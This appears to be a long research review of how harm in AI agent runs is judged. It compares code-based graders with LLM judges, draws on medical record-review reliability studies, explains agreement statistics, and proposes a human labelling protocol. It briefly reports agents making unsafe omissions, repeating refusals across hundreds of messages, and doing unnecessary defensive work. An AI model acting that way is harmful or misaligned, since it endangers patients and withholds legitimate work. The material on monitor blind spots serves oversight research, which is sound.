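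*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge could also apply rules, such as not emailing anyone the task had not authorised. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, received the full transcript and the grader's source code, but missed 12 of the 27 violations that the code caught when it ran. Human reviewers, who did not know which system had flagged what, agreed with the code on all 12. Over a larger set of 14 models, the judge missed 37 of 96 violations.

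Ye and colleagues then gave the judge the complete server logs. It still missed the same 12 violations, and it raised 2 false alarms on 50 clean runs. The judge had the evidence but, unlike the code, did not reliably apply a simple rule over a long text.

This looks like the reverse of Setia and colleagues' result, where the judge easily beat the rules. Much of the difference comes from how each study chose its cases. Ye and colleagues counted only violations that their rules had found, so the rules could not miss any. Setia and colleagues deliberately included harms that the rules were not written for.

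Ghafouri's planted errors allow a fairer comparison, because what counted as an error did not depend on the rules or the judges. The table shows the share of planted errors caught by the test's original grader, Ghafouri's stricter rule checker, and a majority of the six judges.

| Planted error | Runs | Original grader | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
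| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| All eight kinds | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The rule checker and the judges together caught 97%, because they tended to miss different errors. The original grader passed every run in which the agent skipped a laboratory check, a mistake close to the one in the clinic run. The grader had the reference answers, but it examined what the agent ordered, not whether the agent had looked anything up first.

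The 97% figure is probably too high. Ghafouri wrote both the errors and the checker, and kept a run as a correct original only if it passed the checker, so the checker could not raise false alarms on those runs. The simulated system also acknowledges orders without saving them, so a judge inspecting the system's state would have had nothing to examine.

Adding a judge usually raises the number of false alarms. *AgentTrust* (2026), which screens an agent's actions before they run, compared fixed rules alone with a setup in which a judge model also reviewed everything the rules had not blocked. Adding the judge cut the share of risky actions missed from 6.4% to 0.3%, but raised the share of safe actions flagged from 2.1% to 4.8%. In a pilot, consulting the judge only when the rules gave an uncertain result kept about 80% of the improvement with about 30% of the extra false alarms. This requires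 fewer calls to the judge, but the judge never reviews harmful actions that the rules confidently pass.

Someone still has to decide which questions go to a rule and which to a judge. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) says that asking a judge something a line of code could settle wastes money, but visibly. It considers sending a question that needs judgment to a fixed check worse, because the check certifies a run that nobody has assessed. In the clinic, code can establish whether the agent opened the laboratory's system before it cancelled the test. But deciding whether the second entry was really a duplicate takes judgment, and a rule that only looks for two entries with the same name would have approved the cancellation.

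## What has medicine learned from judging harm in patient records?

For decades, hospitals have asked doctors to read patients' files for signs of harm. Like an agent's trajectory, a patient's file is long, was written for other purposes, and doesn't show what would have happened with better care. But hospital reviewers usually know how the patient fared, which nobody knows about the warfarin patient. They still disagree a great deal, so a missing outcome is only part of what makes harm difficult to judge.

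### Screen first, then judge

The standard method comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined 1984 hospital stays in New York State. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) defined an adverse event as an injury caused by medical care rather than the underlying disease that prolonged the stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. It defined negligence as care below the standard expected of doctors in that community.

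Nurses and records analysts first screened 30,121 records for warning signs and passed on about a quarter. Two physicians then independently read each record passed on and scored their confidence that care had caused an injury. Such studies use a six-point scale: 1 means no evidence, 2 slight evidence, 3 a close call just under 50–50, 4 a close call just over 50–50, 5 strong evidence and 6 virtual certainty. An average score of 4 or more counted as an adverse event, and a supervising physician settled disagreements. Brennan and colleagues estimated that 3.7% of hospital stays involved an adverse event and that negligence caused 28% of those events.

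Screening saves doctors' time but misses some cases. When supervisors rescreened a sample, they found that the first screen had caught 89% of the records it should have. If a clinic screened its agent's runs equally well and its pharmacists then recognised 80% of the harmful ones they read, the two steps together would catch about 71% of the harmful runs (0.89 × 0.80).

The cut-off on the scale also matters. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, a review of eight two-stage studies, shows that some studies counted any score of 2 ("slight evidence") or more, while others required 4 ("more likely than not"). These cut-offs will give very different harm rates from the same files.

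The Global Trigger Tool is a later version for hospitals that want to track their own harm rate. Two reviewers look for 54 triggers in the record, read only the parts related to the triggers they find, and stop after 20 minutes. A physician confirms their findings, usually without reading the whole record. In the tool's original form, reviewers grade severity with the medication error index, but do not assess preventability or count harm from omissions. Harm from the clinic agent's failure to check the laboratory's system would therefore not count, although harm from its cancellation of the test could.

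*Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* (Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues, 2013) compared two review methods on the same 350 orthopaedic admissions, with a different team using each. The team using the Harvard method found 151 adverse events, and the team using the trigger method found 99. Yet the two physicians within each team mostly agreed on the events they both read. On the Harvard team they agreed about causation for 93% of these events and about preventability for 100%, and on the trigger team for 88% and 95%. Seen alone, either team's agreement rates would have made its count look very reliable.

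Each team then looked at the events only the other had found, and the totals rose to 155 and 137. Most of the gap therefore came from harms the trigger team had missed rather than from disputes about what counted as harm. The Harvard team knew orthopaedics and the hospital's computer system better, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

### Which question divides reviewers most?

To test reliability, Brennan and colleagues had a second team repeat the physicians' review at two hospitals. The two teams agreed on 89% of adverse event judgments, with a kappa of 0.61. They agreed on 93% of negligence judgments, but kappa was only 0.24, because negligence is rare and two teams that nearly always answer "no" will usually agree by chance.

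These figures compare the verdicts of whole teams, and individual doctors agree less often. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996) covers 7,533 pairs of independent reviews by 127 physicians. The two physicians were in extreme disagreement in 971 cases, and both found an adverse event in only 757. They agreed most about wound infections and least about failures to diagnose or treat, which are closer to the clinic agent's mistake.

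In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) gave 30 physicians the same 319 reports of patients who had done badly after leaving hospital, and asked only whether medical care was responsible. One physician blamed care in 7% of the cases and another in 68%. All 30 agreed that care was not to blame in seven cases, but they never unanimously blamed it.

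Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, asked a Dutch hospital's review committee to judge the preventability of 50 deaths a second time without seeing its earlier verdicts. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, used two older collections in which several doctors had judged whether each death was preventable. They measured what share of the variation in ratings came from real differences between cases rather than from the reviewer or chance.

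| Question | Study | Who judged what | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did care injure the patient? | Brennan and colleagues | Two teams, records from two hospitals | 0.61 |
| | Klein and colleagues | One committee twice, 50 deaths | 0.64 |
| Did care cause this bad outcome? | Forster and colleagues | 30 physicians, 319 cases | 0.26 |
| Was the care negligent? | Brennan and colleagues | Two teams, records from two hospitals | 0.24 |
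| Was the injury preventable? | Klein and colleagues | One committee twice, 23 events | 0.32 |
| Was the death preventable? | Manaseki-Holland and colleagues | 22 UK reviewers, 191 deaths | 0.27 |
| | | 13 US reviewers, 111 deaths | 0.23 |

Doctors generally agree least about preventability and negligence, but they agree nearly as little about cause when they judge it alone. The Dutch results also depended on who presented the case to the committee. The published figures imply that the committee repeated its verdict on preventability for 10 of 12 events when the same specialist presented the case both times, and for 5 of 11 when a different specialist presented it the second time. Kappa was 0.03 in the second group, though with so few events the true value could be much higher.

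Klein and colleagues blame the lack of an agreed definition of "preventable". That may be part of the reason, but *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* suggests that a better instrument won't help much. Clinicians used three instruments that approach preventability differently, and kappa between clinicians was 0.53 to 0.55 with all three. These values are higher than the other kappas for preventability, perhaps because drug errors are easier to judge than care as a whole, which would help the clinic.

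### How 22.7% became 0.5%

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients a year, based on the Harvard study and a similar one in Utah and Colorado. Two years later Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a study of what reviewers mean when they call a death preventable. According to *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001), the study involved 14 internists and drew on 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. It excluded patients admitted only for comfort care and those with advanced cancer.

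The reviewers first answered the question "Was patient death preventable by better quality of care?" on a five-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely not". They then estimated how likely it was that optimal care would have prevented the death. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* gives the results:

| What counts | Share of deaths |
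|---|---|
| At least possibly preventable with optimal care | 22.7% |
| Probably or definitely preventable | 6% |
| Would have lived three months or more in good health with optimal care | 0.5% |

The last figure is so much lower partly because it measures something different. A reviewer can think that care was poor and that better care might have saved the patient, yet believe that someone so ill would probably have died soon anyway. Across the 383 reviews, the average estimated chance that optimal care would have prevented the death was 12.4%, the median was 5%, and about a third of the estimates were zero.

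The other reason is that reviewers disagree. KFF Health News reports that in almost every case where one reviewer blamed an error for the death, most of the others did not. Suppose 100 patients have died, each had a 10% chance of surviving with better care, and one review in twelve wildly overestimates this chance and calls the death preventable. With one review per patient, we would count about eight preventable deaths, but with a dozen per patient, the other reviewers would outvote the overestimates and we would count none. When Manaseki-Holland and colleagues removed this kind of noise from the same US reviews, less than 1% of deaths remained probably or definitely preventable. The UK reviews gave the same result.

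But in the invented example, better care would have saved about ten of the 100 patients. Counting only deaths that were more likely than not preventable misses all ten, just as Waymo's single-response model rounds small chances of a crash down to zero. If the doctors' estimates were accurate, their average of 12.4% would mean that about 14 of the 111 deaths were preventable, although the sample deliberately included extra deaths with possible errors. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues advise against reading the average this way. They see no evidence that doctors' percentages are useful for more than ranking cases, and would rather ask reviewers how good the care was and use the answers to compare hospitals.

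The harshest critic was Lucian Leape, who had helped write both the Harvard study and the Institute's report. His *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (2001) argues that an error matters just as much if the patient was going to die anyway. Most of the 111 deaths had only one or two reviews. The 6% figure was also close to the Harvard study's 8%, so the study he criticized could have been presented as confirming the high estimates.

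Leape's statisticians objected to averaging on a log-odds scale and converting back, which can lower the average when the estimates are skewed. If one death had a 1% chance of being prevented and another had a 50% chance, the ordinary average is 25.5%, but the log-odds method gives about 9%. This is a fair objection to using 0.5% to estimate a death toll. Hayward didn't want the study read as reassurance either, and in Patient Safety Alert's *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001) he said the problem was "definitely big". Newspapers still turned the result into 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year.

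Calling the warfarin patient's case "preventable" would be ambiguous in the same way. The label needs a probability and a time period, such as a 3% lower chance of a serious bleed within three months.

### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know it. A related error, often called outcome bias, is to judge a decision by how it turned out. Both can make a reviewer too harsh when a patient has died.

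*Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) tested whether knowing a patient's outcome changes how physicians judge the care. The researchers took 21 cases in which a patient had been injured and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The 112 anesthesiologists who reviewed the cases tended to judge the same care more harshly when told the injury was permanent.

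Asking reviewers to ignore the outcome probably isn't enough. Baron and Hershey (1988) had people rate medical decisions and gambles, and made sure the raters understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. People rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the outcome was good, even though those who were asked said outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings.

Hiding the outcome makes sense when a reviewer is judging whether the agent acted carefully, but less so when the question is whether the agent caused harm, because the outcome is then part of the evidence, as in Richens and colleagues' formula for harm. A reviewer could judge the conduct first and then see the outcome. The halted clinic run has no outcome to hide, but knowing that the pharmacist intervened might influence a reviewer in a similar way, by suggesting that something was wrong. Cutting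 the record off before the halt would be sensible, though neither experiment tested this.

### Grading advice that no patient received

Doctors now also grade the harm that an AI's advice could do. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for written advice. They altered details to protect the patients. Language models proposed thousands of possible actions, which physicians merged and checked, leaving 4,249. Three physicians from a panel of 29 then rated each action independently.

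They used a nine-point scale. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Scores of 2 and 8 stand for moderate harm, 3 and 7 for mild harm, and 4 to 6 for uncertain actions. The scale covers both omissions and actions, which is useful for a case like the clinic run.

The three ratings fell within two points of each other for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. That is impressive compared with the older studies, but the figure isn't corrected for chance, and it counts scores of 7, 8 and 9 as agreement even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. It mainly shows that specialists agree on whether an action is a good idea. Wu and colleagues call judgments of severe harm "inherently noisy", and count an error as severe only if all three raters did. This rule prevents one overly alarmed rater from determining the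 result, but it can exclude errors that are in fact severe. If each rater independently has an 80% chance of recognising a severe harm, all three will recognise it only 51% of the time.

Across 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions. Giving no advice would have had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than that of any system tested.

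These rates describe what might happen if someone followed the advice exactly and did nothing else. In a randomised part of the study, 101 physicians wrote plans for some of the cases. Those with access to AI did better on average but often left out its good suggestions. Doctors in practice would presumably also ignore some of its bad ones. The automatic grader also pushes the rates up, because it often counts an action as missing if the advice only implies it. Wu and colleagues say the results are not real-world event rates.

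In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), other doctors judged that 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions were unsafe. That range can't be compared directly with the NOHARM figures because the questions and the definition of harm differ.

### What makes reviews more reliable?

Adding reviewers has the best support. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues calculate that a reliable verdict on a single death requires a dozen independent reviews, though estimating a hospital's overall rate requires far fewer per case. Forster and colleagues, who are more optimistic, used a statistical model to infer the true answers from patterns of agreement among reviewers. They estimated that a typical reviewer catches 64% of adverse events and wrongly flags 17% of other cases. If all three of a case's reviewers flag it, the chance of a real adverse event is above 95%.

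However, nearly half of Forster and colleagues' cases were adverse events. If only 10% of a clinic's runs are harmful, a run flagged by all three of its reviewers has about an 86% probability of being harmful, and it takes a fourth agreeing reviewer to pass 95%. The model is also valid only if reviewers make independent mistakes, so it doesn't account for a bias they share.

The case for training is weaker. US reviewers of hospital deaths had one day of training and UK reviewers had a day and a half, but their agreement was still poor. The trainers aimed to eliminate disagreements caused by misunderstanding the form or overlooking pages, so that only differences of opinion remained. This is worth doing, but it doesn't resolve those differences. Experience with record review tended to raise agreement among the 127 New York physicians, while Forster and colleagues found no clear link between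 experience and how readily a doctor blamed care.

Explicit probabilities don't make reviewers more consistent either. In both countries, a scale from 0 to 100 was about as reliable as five verbal categories. In *Appropriateness of Care*, eight physicians estimated patients' chances of outcomes such as a stroke with and without surgery on the neck arteries. Only two physicians' estimates clearly fit their own ratings of when to operate. Numbers are useful because they make such contradictions visible, as they did in Hayward and Hofer's study.

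Discussion is the most misleading remedy, because it seems to work so well. In *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, two reviewers of 35 records went from a kappa of 0.59 to complete agreement after going through the records in depth. But an experiment from 2000, which Klein and colleagues cite, also compared reviewers who had not talked to each other. Thirteen physicians judged whether medical care had caused patients' abnormal laboratory results, first alone and then after discussion in pairs:

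| Reliability | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Between members of the same pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Between members of different pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Each pair had mostly reached its own shared opinion, and another pair would often have reached a different one. Larger groups may not agree even after discussion. In *Anonymous group peer review in surgery morbidity and mortality conference*, about 49 surgeons and trainees reviewed each of 22 cases, and after a group discussion only half of them, on average, saw a problem with the quality of care. If two pharmacists at the clinic discuss the warfarin run, each should write down a label beforehand, and the clinic should measure reliability with pharmacists who didn't take part in the discussion.

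## How far do people agree when they label agent runs?

Suppose the clinic asks two pharmacists to independently label 2,000 of its agent's runs as safe or harmful. Each calls 95% of the runs safe, and they agree on 91.5% of them. That is only one percentage point more than the 90.5% expected if they had each assigned the same share of labels at random.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa compares two raters' agreement with what chance would produce:

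$\kappa = \dfrac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$

Here $p_o$ is the share of runs on which the raters agree. $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same number of "harmful" labels but assigned them at random. For the pharmacists, $p_e = 0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, so kappa is (0.915 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.1. The counts explain why it is so low:

| | B: harmful | B: safe | Total |
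|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| A: safe | 85 | 1,815 | 1,900 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Nearly all of the agreement is on runs that neither pharmacist calls harmful. Pharmacist A calls 100 runs harmful, and B agrees on only 15 of them, compared with the 5 expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$\alpha = 1 - \dfrac{D_o}{D_e}$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement one would expect after pooling all the labels and shuffling them. The pharmacists disagree on 8.5% of runs and shuffled labels would disagree on about 9.5%, so alpha is also about 0.1. Its advantage is flexibility. It works with any number of raters, with gaps where someone skipped a run, and with ordered scales, on which it can weight large disagreements more heavily. If it squares the differences, for example, a 0 against a 3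 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. Fleiss' kappa is a simpler statistic for three or more raters.

Some statisticians think kappa is too low when one label is rare, since it can be near zero even when two raters agree on more than 90% of runs. Kilem Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement at $2\pi(1 - \pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of runs that the raters call harmful. Gwet assumes that raters guess only on difficult runs, so little of their agreement is luck. The table gives both statistics for raters who agree on 91.5% of runs, at different rates of harm.

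| Runs each rater calls harmful | Kappa | AC1 | Harm labels that the other rater shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.91 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.90 | 58% |
| 20% | 0.73 | 0.88 | 79% |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 92% |

The first row shows the problem with AC1. The pharmacists score 0.91, but two raters who each flagged 5% of runs at random would score 0.90, so the clinic can't use AC1 to judge whether the pharmacists recognise harm. Kappa does better here, but it also depends on how common harm is, so kappas from different sets of runs are hard to compare. Publishing the four counts is best, because anyone can calculate all of these figures from them. For rare harm, the last column is the easiest to interpret.

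In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged whether computer-use agents had completed their tasks. They agreed on 97.7% of one agent's runs and 98.6% of another's, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was slightly lower for the second agent (0.86 versus 0.88). The second agent probably completed so few tasks that the students were more likely to agree by chance.

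### What do independent raters agree on?

Several studies had people label the same runs separately. For *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for computer-use agents, two raters checked each run against a safety criterion written for that case. Raters for *AURA-Eval* labelled single thoughts or actions instead of whole runs, and one task was to judge whether the next action was safe. For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts labelled 1,302 runs by web agents for success, unintended side effects and repetition, and a second rater relabelled one agent's runs on one set of tasks. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) had two experts grade every step.

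Yang and colleagues also collected repeated labels for *AgentBoundary*, the test with four versions of each task. Their raters used the same 0-to-3 scales for helpfulness and tool-call safety as the judge models did.

| Source | Question | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| *LPS-Bench* | Did the run meet its safety criterion? | 97.2% (210 of 216 runs) |
| Yang and colleagues | How risky were the tool calls? | 91.5% gave the same score |
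| | How helpful was the run? | 49.6% gave the same score |
| Lù and colleagues | Did the agent succeed? | 89.3% |
| *AgentProcessBench* | How good was each step? | 89.1%, kappa 0.77 |
| *AURA-Eval* | Is the next action safe? | 88.9%, or 0.76 after correcting for chance |

These figures are fairly high, but most are less informative about harm than they look. The 91.5% agreement on tool risk is not corrected for chance, and 14 of the 17 agent configurations in *AgentBoundary* passed the automatic safety check in more than 90% of runs. If the raters gave nearly all runs the top score, chance could explain most of their agreement.

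The disagreements in *AgentBoundary* were also large. When Yang and colleagues compare people with the judge model, they count neighbouring scores as agreement, because a one-point gap often reflects a different sense of severity. Doing the same for comparisons between people raises agreement on tool risk only from 91.5% to 91.7%, so almost every disagreement was by two points or more. A score of 2 is a pass, so when two raters differ by that much, one passes the run and the other fails it. Raters therefore reached opposite verdicts on safety in at least 8.3% of comparisons. On helpfulness, they agreed within one point in 68.2% of comparisons, so they reached opposite verdicts in at least 31.8%. One possible reason is that a refusal counts as helpful if the task was forbidden and unhelpful if it was permitted, so raters first had to decide whether the task was permitted.

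People came within one point of the judge model's helpfulness score in 91.0% of comparisons, far more often than they came within one point of each other. The two rates cover different selections of runs, so the difference may not mean much. Agreement between the judge and the person who labelled a run is also not evidence that a second person would have given the same label.

The 89.3% agreement in *AgentRewardBench* is on whether runs succeeded, but its question about side effects is the closest to harm. The published results for one judge model imply that the experts found side effects in only 72 runs, or about 6%. Two raters who each flagged 6% of runs at random would agree on nearly 89% of all runs, so 89.3% raw agreement on side effects would be barely better than chance.

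The raters for *LPS-Bench* may have agreed so often because someone had already written down what would count as unsafe in each case. A clinic could likewise list the checks that must come before any cancellation. Such a list makes labels more consistent, but it moves part of the judgment to whoever writes it, and two people might write different lists.

Agreement falls when raters have to find errors without such a list. In a pilot for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a system for finding the step that made a run fail, three computer science students examined 1,373 steps from 50 failed runs. They had to cite specific evidence, such as a broken instruction, to mark a step as wrong. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.54. It fell to 0.38 when they decided whether each of 331 lesser errors was later repaired, carried forward or left without effect. This lower agreement is worrying for harm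 labels, because a rater who finds the cancelled blood test has to make the same kind of judgment about whether anything later in the run corrected it.

### Checking a label or choosing one

*ATBench* may not be a real exception, even though a human audit of its 1,000 runs changed only five safe or unsafe verdicts. A planner chose each label before other programs wrote the run. The planner selected from 8 sources of risk, 14 ways to fail, 10 kinds of harm and 2,084 tools.

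Many of its plans produce a pair of runs, an unsafe one in which the agent fails and a safe one in which the risk is absent or the agent handles it properly. Code then rejects malformed tool calls, and a language model rejects runs in which the agent's behaviour doesn't fit the label. These checks probably removed many of the doubtful runs before people saw them.

For the audit, two of five reviewers from the research team separately checked each run alongside its proposed labels, and a third settled disagreements. They changed four verdicts from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. Li and colleagues describe this as a way to correct the dataset, not a study of agreement. They are right, because a reviewer who accepts a label after skimming the run produces the same result as one who accepts it after studying the run.

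In a separate study, three graduate students labeled 50 of the unsafe runs from scratch. The table compares how often the audit kept a proposed label with how often the students' labels matched the audited ones.

| Label | Kept in the audit | Matched by students |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | 87.1% | 84.7% |
| How the agent failed | 86.5% | 67.3% |
| Kind of harm | 93.2% | 84.7% |

The gap is largest for how the agent failed, where the 14 options are close in meaning. A reviewer who would have chosen "improper tool use" may accept "procedural deviation" if it is already there. The sizes of the gaps are uncertain because different people did the two jobs and 50 runs is a small sample. All 50 runs were unsafe, so the study doesn't show how often people labeling from scratch would agree on whether a run was safe.

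*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) provides experimental evidence that a proposed label changes what people choose. In its preregistered experiment, 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with a language model's suggestions on screen. People who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers scored models against the assisted labels, F1, a measure that combines recall and precision, rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels. The texts were not agent runs, but the same problem would arise if a clinic had pharmacists approve a judge model's labels and then used those labels to score the judge.

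In *TRAIL* (2025), a collection of runs with labelled errors, reviewers changed the labels on between 5% and 6% of the model and tool calls they checked. The paper treats this as a sign of high agreement between raters. It may be, but the reviewers could see the labels someone else had already assigned, so they might not have chosen the same ones independently.

People can still make the safety judgements when language models do some of the labelling. For ASSEBench, the test set in *AgentAuditor* (2025), language models first sorted 4,527 records by setting, type of risk and behaviour. Five experts then reviewed each record and decided for themselves whether it was safe. They marked a record "ambiguous" if its content was sound but the verdict was open to dispute, and later judged those records once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one. This is more honest than forcing a single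 verdict, and it lets users check whether a judge's score depends on the disputed cases. The choice between the two standards may be a question of values, which rereading the records would not settle.

### Do longer runs reduce agreement?

*ATBench* runs average nine turns and about 4,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,000 words. Real runs can be far longer. The UK AI Security Institute collected 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting cybersecurity tasks. Most were 100 to 800 messages long, and many exceeded 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word transcript takes 40 minutes to read, so one person would need 4,260 hours, or about two working years, to read 6,390 of them.

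The institute's staff read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks, then used keyword searches and language models to look for the problems they had noticed. They say a tighter protocol for the manual review would have helped, including a sampling procedure that let them bound how common a problem was. They also found that long transcripts can be easy to read. About 30% of one model's transcripts had roughly 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of the same refusal.

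Few studies directly measure how the length of a run affects agreement. The closest comparison comes from the main dataset in *TRAJDEBUG*, where three raters looked for the earliest step that caused each failure. On customer service runs averaging 29 steps, Fleiss' kappa was 0.91. On software runs averaging 120 steps, it was 0.67, and pairs of raters chose the same step 66.7% of the time. The researchers had already removed 24 of the 110 software runs because no two raters had chosen the same step. With those runs included, pairs of raters would have matched about 52% of the time.

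Length may not explain the difference in agreement, because the raters read code in one set and conversations about flights in the other. They had also seen suggestions from three language models, which may have raised agreement on both sets.

The longest runs are in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), for which 22 computer science students looked for the root cause of failures in runs averaging 156 steps. When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of comparisons and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Only a sixth of the mismatches were within five steps. The students therefore mostly disagreed about which mistake mattered, not about exactly where it began. The median gap was zero when they blamed the same part of the system and 42 steps when they blamed different parts.

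These raters were explaining known failures, which is a different task from deciding whether a run was harmful. Two pharmacists might agree that the warfarin run was dangerous while blaming different steps. But they would probably have the same difficulty as these raters if they had to say how much of the danger came from the agent's conduct and how much from the clinic's instructions.

Labelling times suggest that people read long runs less closely. *MAADBench* (2026) reports that labelling an earlier set of 184 failed runs took 84.3 hours, or 27.5 minutes per run. Those runs averaged 22 steps, so labellers spent about 74 seconds per step. The students in *LongRCA Bench* typically took 30 to 40 minutes for runs with seven times as many steps, or 12 to 15 seconds per step. Steps vary in size between datasets, and the students could navigate using factual summaries written by a language model.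 Even so, nobody can check a tool's reply against a patient's file in 15 seconds, so the students must have passed over many steps quickly.

More careful work takes much longer. For *TRAIL*, a first pass took 30 to 40 minutes per run, and verification brought the total to nearly two hours. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judge models, just reviewing the errors those models had flagged took 20 to 30 minutes per run. We can't tell from these times whether people got worse towards the end of a run or a working day, so the effect of fatigue on labelling agent runs remains largely a guess.

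### A protocol for a 300-step run

Imagine that the clinic's agent works through a longer queue, in 300 steps. At the pace of the students in *LongRCA Bench*, one rater would need a little over an hour, and at 74 seconds per step, about six hours. A workable procedure would be:

1. Split the run by patient and keep each tool's reply with the call that produced it.
2. Use code to mark every step that changes a record or sends something. Raters then add steps of their own, including checks that the agent should have made but didn't.
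3. Train the raters on a written definition of harm and some worked examples.
4. Have at least two raters label the run independently as harmful, harmless or undetermined, and cite the steps that support each label.
5. Show the raters any suggestions from a model only after they have submitted their first labels, and save both versions.
6. Ask another person to settle disagreements from the record and the cited steps, and keep the original votes next to the final label.

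If the warfarin renewal is at step 140 and the cancelled test at step 146, splitting the run into equal blocks could separate them, and each would look harmless by itself. Splitting by patient keeps them together. The code in the second step marks both, and a rater can add that the agent did not check the laboratory's system. Some harms cross patients, as when an agent copies one person's dose into another's file, so each rater should also read all the marked steps in order before choosing a label.

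In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that does some of the clerical work. It turns records in six common formats into an ordered list of steps and calculates agreement between any two annotators. Huang and colleagues built it because research teams kept writing such tools for one study and then throwing them away.

Labelling before seeing any suggestions has the best support, which comes from the experiment with 410 people. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which tests whether coding agents do unnecessary defensive work, goes further by hiding both the other expert's decisions and the judge's prediction. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset of labelled texts, also withheld the model's answers until people had made a first judgment, and the answers were still useful at that stage because they revealed some examples that people had overlooked.

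The evidence that training helps people agree on labels is encouraging but weak. In *LongRCA Bench*, pairs of students chose the same step 24.7% of the time in the practice round and 40.3% in the main round, using the same definition. But the runs were different, so practice may not explain the whole improvement. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), a study of driving risk, reports that two researchers labeled inconsistently at first, especially in ambiguous cases. Worked examples clarified what counted as a risk and when to abstain, and the study concludes that people can learn to label consistently.

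Citing steps makes a label easier to check but doesn't guarantee agreement. The students in the *TRAJDEBUG* pilot had to cite evidence for every error, and their kappa was still only 0.54. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recommend citations mainly for language models, which sometimes report things that are not in the record. They also advise splitting long transcripts because models struggle with them. They present their recommendations as current good practice, not universal rules, and call for systematic research into some of them. It seems reasonable that splitting transcripts would help people too, but confirming this would require a test in which some raters get a split run and others get the same run whole.

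Marking candidate steps can lead raters to miss harm elsewhere in the run. Hospital reviewers who read only the parts of a file around warning signs missed many injuries that a fuller reading found. At least one rater should therefore read a random selection of the segments with the marks removed. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading about five turns before and after any moment of interest. That may be enough to catch a wrong dose, but not a check that the agent skipped 50 steps earlier.

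Adjudication produces a single label but doesn't show that it is correct. Zhang and colleagues had two experts resolve disagreements, and they caution that their agreement figures do not estimate the accuracy of the final labels. Researchers often drop runs that remain unclear: 6 of 216 in *LPS-Bench*, 24 of 110 software runs in *TRAJDEBUG*, and 60 of 1,200 in *LongRCA Bench*, though some of those 60 had other defects. Dropping them makes the reference labels cleaner but the remaining runs easier, so both people and judge models will look better than they would in a real clinic. Researchers can keep unclear runs in the count by marking them "undetermined".

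Keeping the original votes takes almost no extra work. *AURA-Eval* stores each rater's label separately from the final one, so anyone can see that its three raters were unanimous on 70 of 84 actions and split two to one on the other 14. Zhang and colleagues used their students' votes to check whether disagreement affected their conclusions. They compared six automatic methods for finding the root cause on 294 runs, then repeated the comparison 10,000 times, each time using one randomly chosen student's label for each run. The same method found the exact step most often every time, although its average score was only 23.5%. Labels that people often disagree on can therefore be good enough to identify the best method, but they don't reliably show how often that method is right.

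## How should harms that are spread thin or disputed be labelled?

Suppose an update makes the clinic's agent ask patients one more question before each renewal, and answering takes half a minute. If a million patients use the same software, together they lose over 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. A rater who reads any one of these runs will call it harmless, however carefully they read, because each patient loses only half a minute.

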